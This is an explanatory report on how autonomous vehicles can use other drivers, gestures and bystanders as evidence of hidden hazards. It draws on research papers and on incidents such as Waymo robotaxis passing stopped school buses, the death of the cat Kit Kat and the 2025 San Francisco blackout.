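*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) filled in these squares from the behaviour of the driver blocking the view. To learn how drivers behave with and without a pedestrian ahead, the researchers had five people each spend about an hour in a driving simulator, repeatedly approaching a crosswalk. In half of the trials, a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop. An algorithm sorted the drivers' distance from the crosswalk, speed and acceleration into ten typical patterns, and the researchers calculated how often each pattern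 occurred when a given square was occupied. These frequencies correspond to the 90% and 5% in the example.

The resulting maps were much closer to the truth than maps from lidar alone. On a score where lower is better, they averaged 0.169, against 1.085 for the standard method. The advantage was large at the start of a trial and small by the end, when the scores were 0.289 and 0.377.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried the method on short video clips of real streets. The probability that the model assigned to the pedestrian's true position rose from 0.064 to 0.257 when the driver had stopped, but only to 0.080 when the driver was slowing down. When the driver was moving fast, it fell to 0.002, so an AV using this model would have become more confident that a spot was empty while someone was standing in it. The researchers attribute this error to missing context and to having few examples of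 cars at a steady speed.

A steady speed is hard to interpret because a driver may hold it on an open road or behind another car. The model in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) allows for this by taking one second of a driver's movement and assigning probabilities to 100 learned patterns of what may lie ahead. When a driver brakes, the most likely patterns have something in front of the car. When a driver holds a constant speed, an open lane and a lane full of traffic can be about equally likely.

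The model then combines the maps from all the drivers the AV can see. In one example from a real intersection without signals, the AV is waiting to turn right, and a car waiting to turn left blocks its view of oncoming traffic. While that car waits, the model marks the hidden lane as occupied, and another car is indeed passing there. When the waiting car starts to turn, the model marks the lane as free. The whole process runs 56 times a second, fast enough for use on the road.

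Itkina and colleagues report that their method correctly classified 72% of the hidden squares, compared with 68% for a version of the earlier method. The gain came from empty squares, which made up the majority. On occupied squares, their method was 66% accurate, compared with 83% for the earlier method, which was more likely to classify hidden squares as occupied. For a vehicle deciding whether to pull out, classifying an occupied square as free is the worse mistake.

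A better map is useful only if it changes how the vehicle drives. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, connected the inference to a planner. They assume that drivers roughly minimise a combination of things like risk and delay, so they are unlikely to act in ways that increase it. Braking adds delay, but is worthwhile if it avoids hitting a pedestrian, so seeing a driver brake makes it more probable that a pedestrian is there.

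In one simulation, an AV drove beside a human-driven car that hid a pedestrian. An aggressive planner, which ignored what it couldn't see, braked hard once the pedestrian came into view but still failed to yield. A conservative planner slowed down even when nobody was crossing. A third planner, which used the human driver's behaviour as evidence, prepared to stop when that driver slowed and otherwise kept its speed. The simulation covered a single scene in which the human driver had a clear view and reacted sensibly, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it would fail in traffic.

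The planner can adopt the speed of surrounding traffic as its target, but the legal limit remains a fixed constraint, so it cannot follow other drivers above the limit. It also saves computation by ignoring any possibility whose probability falls below a set threshold. However, a few cars driving past a hidden pedestrian could push the estimated probability that someone is there below the threshold, and the planner would then stop allowing for the pedestrian at all.

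*Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (2022) extends the approach from roads to crowds, where a person who slows down or detours may be avoiding someone the robot can't see. During training, one network receives the complete map and another receives only what the robot would detect. The second learns to produce the same internal description as the first, using people's movements to fill in the missing parts.

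Both methods for combining evidence from several drivers treat each driver as a separate source. Sun and colleagues multiply the drivers' probabilities together when estimating how a group is behaving. Itkina and colleagues use a rule that has a similar effect. With their settings, if three drivers each suggest a 60% chance that a square is occupied, the combined figure is about 75%, even if two of the drivers were watching only the car in front.

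### Information cascades

Queueing is the simplest way for drivers' actions to stop being independent evidence. Drivers who are free to choose can also copy one another. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of how sensible people can make a mistake by copying one another. The second group called this an information cascade, in which people copy those before them, so many actions provide only as much evidence as a few.

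Suppose a crash has left one lane of a road either passable or unsafe, with equal odds. Drivers arrive one at a time. Each gets a glimpse of the lane that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier drivers did but not what they glimpsed. The first driver acts on their own glimpse. If the second driver's glimpse disagrees with the first driver's action, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the second driver also acts on their own glimpse.

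If the first two drivers drive through, a third driver whose own glimpse suggests danger has two pieces of evidence that the road is safe and one that it isn't, and so drives through as well. The fourth driver can work out that the third would have driven through whatever they glimpsed, so the third car adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and the fourth and every later driver also drive through, whatever they glimpse.

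If the lane is unsafe, the first two drivers both get it wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both get it right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process in effect starts again with the next pair. A long line of drivers therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time (9 / (9 + 49)). If 51 drivers had each relied on their own glimpse, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. An AV arriving behind the fiftieth car may see that nearly all of them make the same choice, but that agreement may rest on only two drivers' glimpses.

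A cascade is easy to break because so little evidence supports it. One driver with a clearly better view, or a police officer, can reverse it. An AV that can see the hazard directly should not disregard what it sees just because many drivers have made the same choice.

Drivers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. A plastic bag that looks like an animal may fool all of them. Suppose that in 1% of approaches with no hazard, something harmless makes every driver stop, and that this 1% is part of the 5% in the earlier example. If three drivers stop without having looked at each other, the chance of a hazard then rises to about 60% rather than 99%.

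### Which traffic cues suggest independent judgement?

An AV cannot ask drivers why they stopped, but it can often see whether they had a choice and whether they had a view.

The direction other cars are coming from is probably the most useful cue. If two cars approach the same spot from opposite sides and both stop short of it, they are unlikely to be queueing. Cars stopped in separate lanes with open road ahead are nearly as good evidence, provided that each driver can see the spot. Three cars nose to tail in one lane should count as little more than one.

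Timing also helps. When drivers in a queue brake because the car ahead did, their brake lights come on one after another from front to back. If the third car brakes before the second, or all three brake at once, the drivers have more likely reacted to something on the road. The evidence is even better if a driver arrives after the earlier cars have left and swerves around the same patch of road, because that driver had nobody to copy.

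Breaking a pattern is also informative. If four cars drive through a gap and the fifth stops with clear space ahead, its driver probably has a reason. An AV that averages its neighbours' behaviour would give the fifth car little influence. Landolfi and Dragan's copying car has the same weakness, because it follows its neighbours most closely when they all act alike, as they do in a cascade.

These cues are evidence of what drivers noticed but not of what they were willing to ignore, which matters when the drivers are breaking the law.

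### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a robotaxi that stopped for these signals and then drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, released this preliminary account on 3 March.

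At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, an eastbound turning lane, no central divider and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. Texas law required traffic to stop.

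An empty Waymo coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before an answer came, a fourth car passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all, counting the Waymo, and nobody crashed.

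Shepardson's Reuters report, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), says that passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask the assistant a question. The board's account is consistent with this but gives only the order of events, so the software might have asked anyway. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), also overstates the board's findings, since the board had not determined a cause. The assistant's answer was wrong, but the board has not explained why the assistant gave it or why the vehicle needed to ask.

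While the Waymo stood still, it also gave a driver behind it good reason to think that stopping was right. When the Waymo left, that driver may have concluded that the bus had finished loading, or may have been tired of waiting.

### Why passing cars should not outweigh a stop arm

Suppose an AV treats passing cars as evidence about whether a stopped school bus has its signals on. Half of all stopped school buses do, and the AV's cameras detect the signals 95% of the time when they are on and falsely detect them 1% of the time when they are off. Once the cameras detect signals, the chance that they are on is 99%. Suppose also that drivers pass a bus with its signals off 95% of the time, and that four cars pass this one. Their effect on the 99% estimate depends on how often drivers pass a bus with its signals on, and on whether the later drivers copied the first.

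| Drivers pass an active bus | Four independent decisions | Last three copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1% chance the signals are on | 91% |
| 40% of the time | 75% | 98% |

The cameras have detected the same lights and stop arms in all four cases, but the AV's conclusion ranges from near certainty that the signals are on to near certainty that they are off. The conclusion depends on two assumptions that the AV can't check in the few seconds available. A designer gets the worst result by assuming that drivers are law-abiding and independent, although that assumption sounds reasonable.

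Drivers often break the law around school buses. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates that drivers passed buses illegally 39.3 million times in the 2024–25 school year and 38.4 million times in 2025–26. School Transportation News' *Illegal school bus passing numbers indicate decrease still too many* reports that 101,334 bus drivers, about a quarter of the national total, counted 56,024 illegal passings on a single day. The association scaled this count up to all bus drivers and 180 school days to get the 2025–26 estimate.

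The total is rough, because one day may not represent a year and the bus drivers who took part may differ from those who did not. It also doesn't show what share of cars pass illegally, because nobody counted the cars that stopped. But roughly one illegal passing per day for every two bus drivers is enough to show that a car passing a bus is weak evidence that the bus's signals are off.

The methods for using people as sensors assume that drivers react to what they see. A driver who passes an extended stop arm has either missed it or ignored it, and is a poor sensor either way. The bus also hid any child stepping out in front of it from the drivers passing in the lane beside it, so the fact that they got through safely was no evidence that the next car would.

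The AV should base its decision on the school bus's lights and stop arm, which create the duty to stop and which it can observe directly. Passing cars are a reason to check the signals again, in case the software has mistaken a parked bus for a loading one. If the lights are still flashing on the second check, more passing cars should not change the decision. Other drivers are more useful as evidence when they stop than when they pass. If they stop for a bus whose lights the AV can't see, it is sensible for the AV to stop too, and the main drawback is a short delay.

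### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo had already had trouble with school buses the previous autumn. On 22 September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and went down its other side past the extended stop arm, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That document opened an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

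Waymo later said the cause was a faulty inference about other road users. Its software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicts what others intend to do, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would drive on to clear the way. This account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December for a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

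The recall was a software update that Waymo had installed on all the vehicles, without garage visits, between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo was right to rank the visible signals above a guess about what someone else wants.

It did not stop the incidents. The Austin school district had documented 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator to Waymo (Topka, 2025). In one, the car passed "while the student was still in the road", according to a letter from the district quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Waymo refused the district's request to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

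Blad reports that on 19 December, a Waymo drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 incidents (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Two days after the East Oltorf Street case, another occurred on a special-needs route. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, 2026, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

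Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports that humans committed the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations that year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a loading bus. Blad reports that some of the district's videos show people passing alongside the automated cars. This makes it even harder to tell a software fault from a response to other traffic.

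In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the safety board's final report 12 to 24 months after its investigation began in January 2026.

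The regulator also wants to know what caused the later incidents, which may not be the fault that Waymo described in the recall. On East Oltorf Street, the car stopped, sent a human a question about the bus's signals, and left after the human gave the wrong answer. Even software that ranks active signals above everything else will drive past a bus if it registers them as off.

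## Can the vehicles understand gestures and bystanders?

People at a road anomaly also communicate deliberately, and a robotaxi queued behind the fallen mattress has to decide how to respond to the volunteer's arm movements. Its software must find the person, track the body, classify the movement, work out who it is meant for, judge whether the person has authority, and choose a manoeuvre that the signal permits. If each of these six steps succeeded 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all six would succeed only about 74% of the time.

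### From a raised arm to a manoeuvre

AVs already find people, because they have to avoid hitting them. To interpret a gesture, the software also needs to know what the limbs are doing. Pose-estimation software marks the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other points in each video frame, which reduces the person to a moving stick figure. Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026), in *Gesture Matters*, use 17 points. Someone far away fills fewer pixels than someone nearby, so they rescale each point:

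(position of the point − midpoint of the hips) / size of the torso

Scaling a raised hand's position by the size of the person's torso gives it roughly the same coordinates at any distance. The torso is a good reference because its size hardly changes while someone gestures.

A classifier then assigns the movement to a category such as "stop" or "go". It needs the hand's speed as well as its position, because a hand held still near the head may be an order to stop, while one moving quickly at the same height is more likely a greeting.

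It is harder to tell whom the gesture is for. An officer at a crossroads may stop one car with one arm and wave others on with the other, so two drivers looking at the same officer should do opposite things. The direction of the officer's face and torso helps, and sound may too. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes using whistles and sirens to link a person's gestures to the vehicle they are meant for. Human drivers often confirm whom a gesture is for by nodding or waving back. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) cites evidence that pedestrians who signal to an AV may also expect an acknowledgement. If the car showed how it had interpreted the gesture before it moved, the person could correct a mistake.

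A stick figure leaves out the uniform, so it gives almost no evidence of authority. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) provides 250 sequences for training such software, and they contain only the positions of people's joints. Software trained on them alone would give the same answer for a police officer and for a teenager copying one. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the perception stage to report two confidence levels, one for the gesture's meaning and one for the legitimacy of the person making it.

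The planning stage then has to combine the gesture with the role of the person making it. An officer's forward wave may direct a car through a red light, but the same wave from another driver only means that driver is giving up their turn. The planner also has to keep track of earlier gestures, because a driver stopped by an officer is supposed to stay put after the officer lowers the arm and turns to the next car. Software that labels each moment separately will output "stop" and then "no gesture". If the planner treats "no gesture" as permission to go, the car will set off while the officer is looking the other way.

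### How accurately software classifies police gestures

Tandon and colleagues describe a recogniser that identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions, taking about 0.6 seconds. A harder test is to recognise gestures in continuous video using only past frames, as a moving car must. Li, Gao and Fu (2026) ran this test in *RSC-GestureNet* on eight Chinese police commands, including stop, go forward, slow down and pull over, plus a ninth category for no command. Their software labels each moment using roughly the last two seconds of movement, and gives less weight to joints that the pose tracker has located poorly.

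The software was right 93.3% of the time. Most of the video contains no command, so a program that always answered "no command" would be right 56.6% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore also report an average that counts each of the nine categories equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. On that measure the software scored 91.7%, the best of the systems they compared.

"Stop" was the weakest category. The software recognized 91% of the moments when the officer signalled stop, and when it output "stop" it was right 81% of the time. It labelled most of the missed moments "no command" rather than "go forward" or "turn", partly because the training added a penalty for mistaking a stop for an order to move. That is the better kind of error if the car is already standing still, but a car approaching the officer at 30 miles per hour would keep going, just as it would if the software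 had output "go forward".

When Li and colleagues artificially darkened some of the test videos, the average score fell to about 81%. If the software answers only the 90% of cases in which it is most confident, its error rate falls from nearly 7% to about 3%. In the remaining cases, an AV could slow down or ask a remote assistant.

These figures probably overstate how well the technology works. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, criticises a public collection of Chinese police gestures that appears to be the one Li and colleagues used, or an early version of it. The collection has 21 videos of people imitating police officers, some indoors and some on a sidewalk. The labels also start late, which gives the software extra time to recognise each gesture. A score of 93% on people carefully performing a standard set of movements is weak evidence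 that the software could understand an officer at a crash who is holding a torch in one hand and talking into a radio.

### Ordinary pedestrians

Pedestrians have no manual of gestures. Mahdi and colleagues sorted 180 outdoor videos into "stop", "go", "thanks or greeting" and "no gesture". Their classifier was right 87% of the time when it used both position and speed, 83% with position alone, and 67% with speed alone. It recognised only 71% of the stop gestures and mistook others for thanks, greetings or an invitation to go. These percentages are consistent with a test on just 54 videos, 17 of which showed a stop, so one or two different clips would have changed them noticeably. The videos were also easy to interpret, because each showed a single person cropped from the background, and the researchers had cut out the frames before and after the gesture.

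On a busy street, the software has to pick out the few people who are gesturing. Mahdi and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 2% of pedestrians make an explicit gesture before crossing. Suppose the share is 2%, and the software detects 90% of real gestures but wrongly reports a gesture for 5% of other pedestrians. As with the braking van, only 27% of the reports would then be real, and the rest would be false alarms, such as people scratching their heads or hailing a friend.

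The recogniser would be much more reliable at a road anomaly. If half of the people near a blocked lane are signalling to drivers, about 95% of the gestures it reports would be real. An AV should therefore give more weight to a wave when other evidence suggests that something is wrong. Pedestrians may also gesture more often around driverless cars, since they did so in 70% of their encounters with AVs in a virtual-reality study cited by Mahdi and colleagues.

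### Tests of vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In principle, it can use the cones, the fluorescent vest and the crumpled car that a stick figure leaves out. Several groups have tested whether general models of this kind can interpret traffic gestures without special training.

For *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025), Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer filmed an actor in front of a white wall performing eight signals, such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow". On a scale from 0 to 1, the three models they tested scored between 0.14 and 0.39 at classifying short segments of the clips. Descriptions by licensed drivers scored 0.70. One model classified 56 of 62 segments as "stop", and another classified 53 as "hail".

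The drivers' own score shows how ambiguous a gesture can be without context. In the "reverse" clip, the actor pushes both palms towards the camera and draws them back. One model called this a stop gesture, and a human annotator also thought it looked like a signal to stop or slow down. On a real street, a driver who saw a fire engine trying to get out behind the actor would have known the gesture meant "reverse".

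Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, searched 346 dashcam clips of pedestrians and found explicit gestures to the driver in only 23. They gave frames from these clips to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which missed the gesture or gave an uncertain answer in 21 of the 23. Most of the gestures were small and quick, such as a nod or a hand raised at waist height, sometimes holding a shopping bag. GPT-4o also gave wrong or uncertain answers for 26 of 46 clips without any gesture. In some of these, the pedestrian was holding a phone or adjusting a hat, but in more of them the pedestrian was just looking at the car or already crossing.

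Even a model that identifies a gesture correctly may choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight written settings. An open palm calls for an immediate stop if the person is standing in a lane of moving traffic, caution if the car is waiting at a crosswalk, and no response in a living room. GPT-4o identified the gesture correctly 98.4% of the time but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A program that ignored the photograph and gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%.

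Kim and colleagues then told the models in words which gesture the person was making. GPT-4o's score rose only to 56.2%, so failure to recognize the gesture was not the main problem. In a quarter of the cases, the right response was to check or to ask a human. GPT-4o chose this option about as often as it should have, but frequently in the wrong cases. Of the other four models, one chose it 16 times in 4,800 and the rest never did, which would be a serious fault in a vehicle that relies on calling for remote assistance at the right times.

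The researchers decided which responses were right, and some of their choices are debatable. They did not give the same test to any humans. All the models in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, and models have improved greatly since, so the scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. The gap between naming a gesture and knowing how to respond to it is still worth measuring in newer models, because GPT-4o would have looked nearly perfect on a test of recognition alone.

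### What robotaxis on the road recognise

Some commercial robotaxis can respond to traffic police, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD that Tandon and colleagues cite. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, said in 2025 that Waymo's cars could interpret an officer's hand signals. Neither statement includes a success rate.

Waymo's recall a year later shows that the ability had gaps. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026 the company recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and intersections that people were controlling by hand. The remedy was a software update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles and describes the fault at intersections as a failure to *stay* stopped for police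 hand signals. This suggests that the cars recognised the order, stopped, and then left too early, much as the robotaxi on East Oltorf Street did at the school bus. A planner that stops applying an order once the officer's arm comes down would behave like this, although the cause could be something else.

Police also direct traffic with their vehicles. In a rolling roadblock, for example, police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. Hogan writes that one of the incidents behind California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving that month involved a car that tried to pass a rolling roadblock. Software that looks only for hand signals would miss this kind of order.

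### The death of Kit Kat

Bystanders who need a car to stay still may not gesture at all. At about 11:40 p.m. on 27 October 2025, a Waymo was waiting for passengers outside Randa's Market on 16th Street in San Francisco. Witnesses told Mission Local (2025) that Kit Kat, the shop's cat, sat in front of the car for about seven seconds and then walked underneath it.

Meg Brigman, who had petted the cat 20 minutes earlier, crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out, but he retreated towards the back. She stepped away, the car pulled out, and a rear tyre ran over him. He scrambled onto the sidewalk, where people from the bars called emergency vets, but he died at a clinic. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reconstructed these events from Brigman's account and the shop's security footage.

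Waymo first said that a cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", but the video contradicts this. Mission Local (2025) later reported that the cat was under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved, and that Brigman backed off a couple of feet only seconds before the car left. Waymo explained that it had not mentioned her because it did not want to imply that she was to blame. This doesn't explain why Waymo said the cat had only just run under the car.

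Waymo said the car pulled away because the pedestrian had moved out of its path. A spokeswoman also confirmed that the cars have no sensors underneath and, like human drivers, can't see the road below them.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. A human driver who watched a cat walk under the bumper would know it was still there. Cummings also said that AVs have no memory, which is too strong as a general claim. Software can keep a hidden object on its map, and the maps described earlier even include estimates of what is behind a parked van. It also isn't clear from either newspaper whether the car had detected the cat at all, and if it hadn't, memory would not have helped.

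The car did have another source of information in Brigman. It treated her correctly as an obstacle, waiting for her to move and not hitting her. But people rarely kneel in a street at midnight to look under a taxi unless something is there. Her behaviour was evidence about a place the sensors could not reach, like the braking of a driver who can see a hidden crosswalk. When she stood up and stepped back, she was no longer an obstacle, but the evidence was as good as before. She was empty-handed, so whatever she had been reaching for was probably still under the car.

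Wansley told The New York Times that people make this inference all the time but that it "sounds like a hard problem" for an automated system. A complete solution would be hard because people also crouch beside cars to tie their shoes, pick up coins and take photographs, but a partial one need not be. Without having to detect a cat, the software could hold a parked car for half a minute after anyone has knelt beside it and looked or reached underneath, and meanwhile send the images to a remote assistant. The robotaxi would also wait briefly each time someone tied a shoelace next to it.

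Brigman believes that a human driver would have stopped to ask her what was wrong. Nobody can check this, and The New York Times notes that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year. Still, she could have spoken to a driver. Instead, she wondered whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, and froze. A passenger can reach Waymo's staff by pressing a button on the car's screen, but bystanders were officially supposed to scan a QR code on the outside of the car, which opens a web page with contact details. Few people could have done that and reached someone in 25 seconds.

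Zeidan wants sensors under the cars that can detect living things. Brigman, who still calls herself a supporter of Waymo, wants them too, along with a way for people outside to communicate with the car. Sensors would detect a living thing under the car even when no bystander is around to notice it. They would not help a passenger whose coat is caught in the door, or a driver who can see that the road ahead has collapsed. A way to call for help would cover all of these cases, as long as someone is there to use it and the car stops without waiting for a human to answer.

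### People who block or mislead the car

Anything that lets a bystander hold a car in place will also work for someone with bad intentions. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a robotaxi and asked the passenger for her phone number. She shouted at them to move, but the car could not go forward without hitting them, so the same waiting that might have saved Kit Kat kept her trapped.

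The men physically blocked the car, so they did not need to deceive its software. Better gesture recognition could have freed the car only by prompting some other action, such as reversing, turning round or calling the police. Pranksters can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, which weakens the objection that they would abuse an emergency button on the outside. A button that held the car for only 30 seconds and connected the person to a human would give pranksters little new power, and someone like Brigman would no longer have to risk stepping in front of a car that might move.

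Bystanders may also give false directions. Anyone can buy a fluorescent vest and wave a robotaxi into a closed street, perhaps as a joke or to rob the passenger. A well-meaning volunteer may look the same, and may be just as dangerous after failing to notice a motorcycle. The software can seldom judge a stranger's motives, but it can check the route they indicate. Who gives the directions hardly matters if the route is clear and the car could lawfully take it anyway.

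If an AV obeyed everyone, any passer-by could control where it goes. Ignoring everyone would protect it from pranks, but it would also wait behind a mattress until the road was clear, disregard a parent shouting that a child was under the wheels, and drive past police officers signalling to it.

How readily an AV should obey a stranger's signal depends on whether the person wants it to stop or go. Suppose that 100 strangers signal to an AV to stop, and only five have a good reason. If the car waits 30 seconds for each of them, it loses 50 minutes in all and may avoid five injuries. Now suppose that 100 strangers wave it forward, and 95 are right that the way is clear. If the car obeys them all, it saves some time on 95 occasions and drives into danger on five. An AV can therefore stop for almost anyone, at least briefly, but when a stranger waves it forward, it should use its own sensors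 to check that the way is clear. It also needs good evidence that the person has authority before it follows a wave through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road.

Even a brief stop may be too long for a passenger under threat. If she presses the help button and says the men outside are frightening her, her report is better evidence about them than any gesture, and the car should stop treating them as harmless. It still can't drive through them, but it can leave as soon as there is a gap.

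## What happened when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark along main roads, police officers directed traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home. A great many robotaxis needed answers from humans at the same time, whereas on East Oltorf Street only one robotaxi had needed an answer.

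Most of the numbers come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service in AVs. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency records as well as the agency's own. Both sides had a stake in the commission's response, since Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety issue for it to address, while the city wanted new requirements and access to Waymo's data.

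### A correct rule and a request for confirmation

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe and appropriate to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from the week of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days.

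Waymo has not published its detailed reasoning, but such a check would make sense on an ordinary day. Low sun can wash out a working signal's lamps so that the signal looks dark on camera. A car that treated it as a four-way stop could pull out in front of drivers who have a green light. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that one working signal in 1,000 looks dark on camera. About half of the signals that look dark are then working, so it is worth asking a human. In a neighbourhood where nine signals in ten have lost power, only about one in 9,000 of the signals that look dark would be working, at the same error rate. Asking is then almost pointless, but a car that has no information about the blackout will keep doing it.

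The cars managed most junctions without much trouble. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

### How the requests outran the staff

The two filings give the following times, some of them approximate.

| Time | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic signals are already dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
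| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park or recall its cars | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest volume of reports about AVs | SFMTA |

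Neither filing gives the number of requests the cars sent or the number of assistants answering them, but invented figures can show how a modest surge causes long delays. Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars start sending 25, so the backlog grows by five a minute. After eight minutes, 40 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach an assistant. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the delay is seven and a half minutes. If the cars then send only 15 requests a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear.

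The waiting also makes traffic worse. A car stopped at a junction interrupts the turn-taking among human drivers and holds up the vehicles behind it, some of which may be robotaxis that also need guidance. Fortune describes videos of Waymos stopping abruptly with their hazard lights on, and of others halting in the middle of the junction while drivers swerved round them. Tyler Cervini, who lives in the Mission District, counted five Waymos at the dark signal outside his apartment. His Uber driver had to weave between them to pick him up.

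After rides were suspended at 5:55 pm, the cars still had to drive to a depot or a parking space, often through more dark signals. This probably helps explain why the city received the most reports in the two hours after the suspension, although some people may also have reported problems late.

### What the city recorded

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving AVs between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It counted several calls about the same incident as one and left out complaints that gave no location. Most reports came from members of the public who called 311, the city's non-emergency line. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one AV, and a fifth of the reports mentioned emergency services.

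Fire department records describe three incidents in which a Waymo got in the way, including the one at the substation. At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a stationary Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, the second time to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say what happened to the patient.

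At 5:32 pm, firefighters set out for a burning building near Grant Avenue, and the city sent AV companies a message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue delayed another crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of that time on hold, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The emergency call centre received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with AVs.

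Waymos also blocked vehicles belonging to Muni, the city's public transit service, in seven of the 42 incidents. One Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes this count is far too low, because its staff were busy keeping buses and trains moving and often reported problems only by word of mouth.

### Disputes over the count

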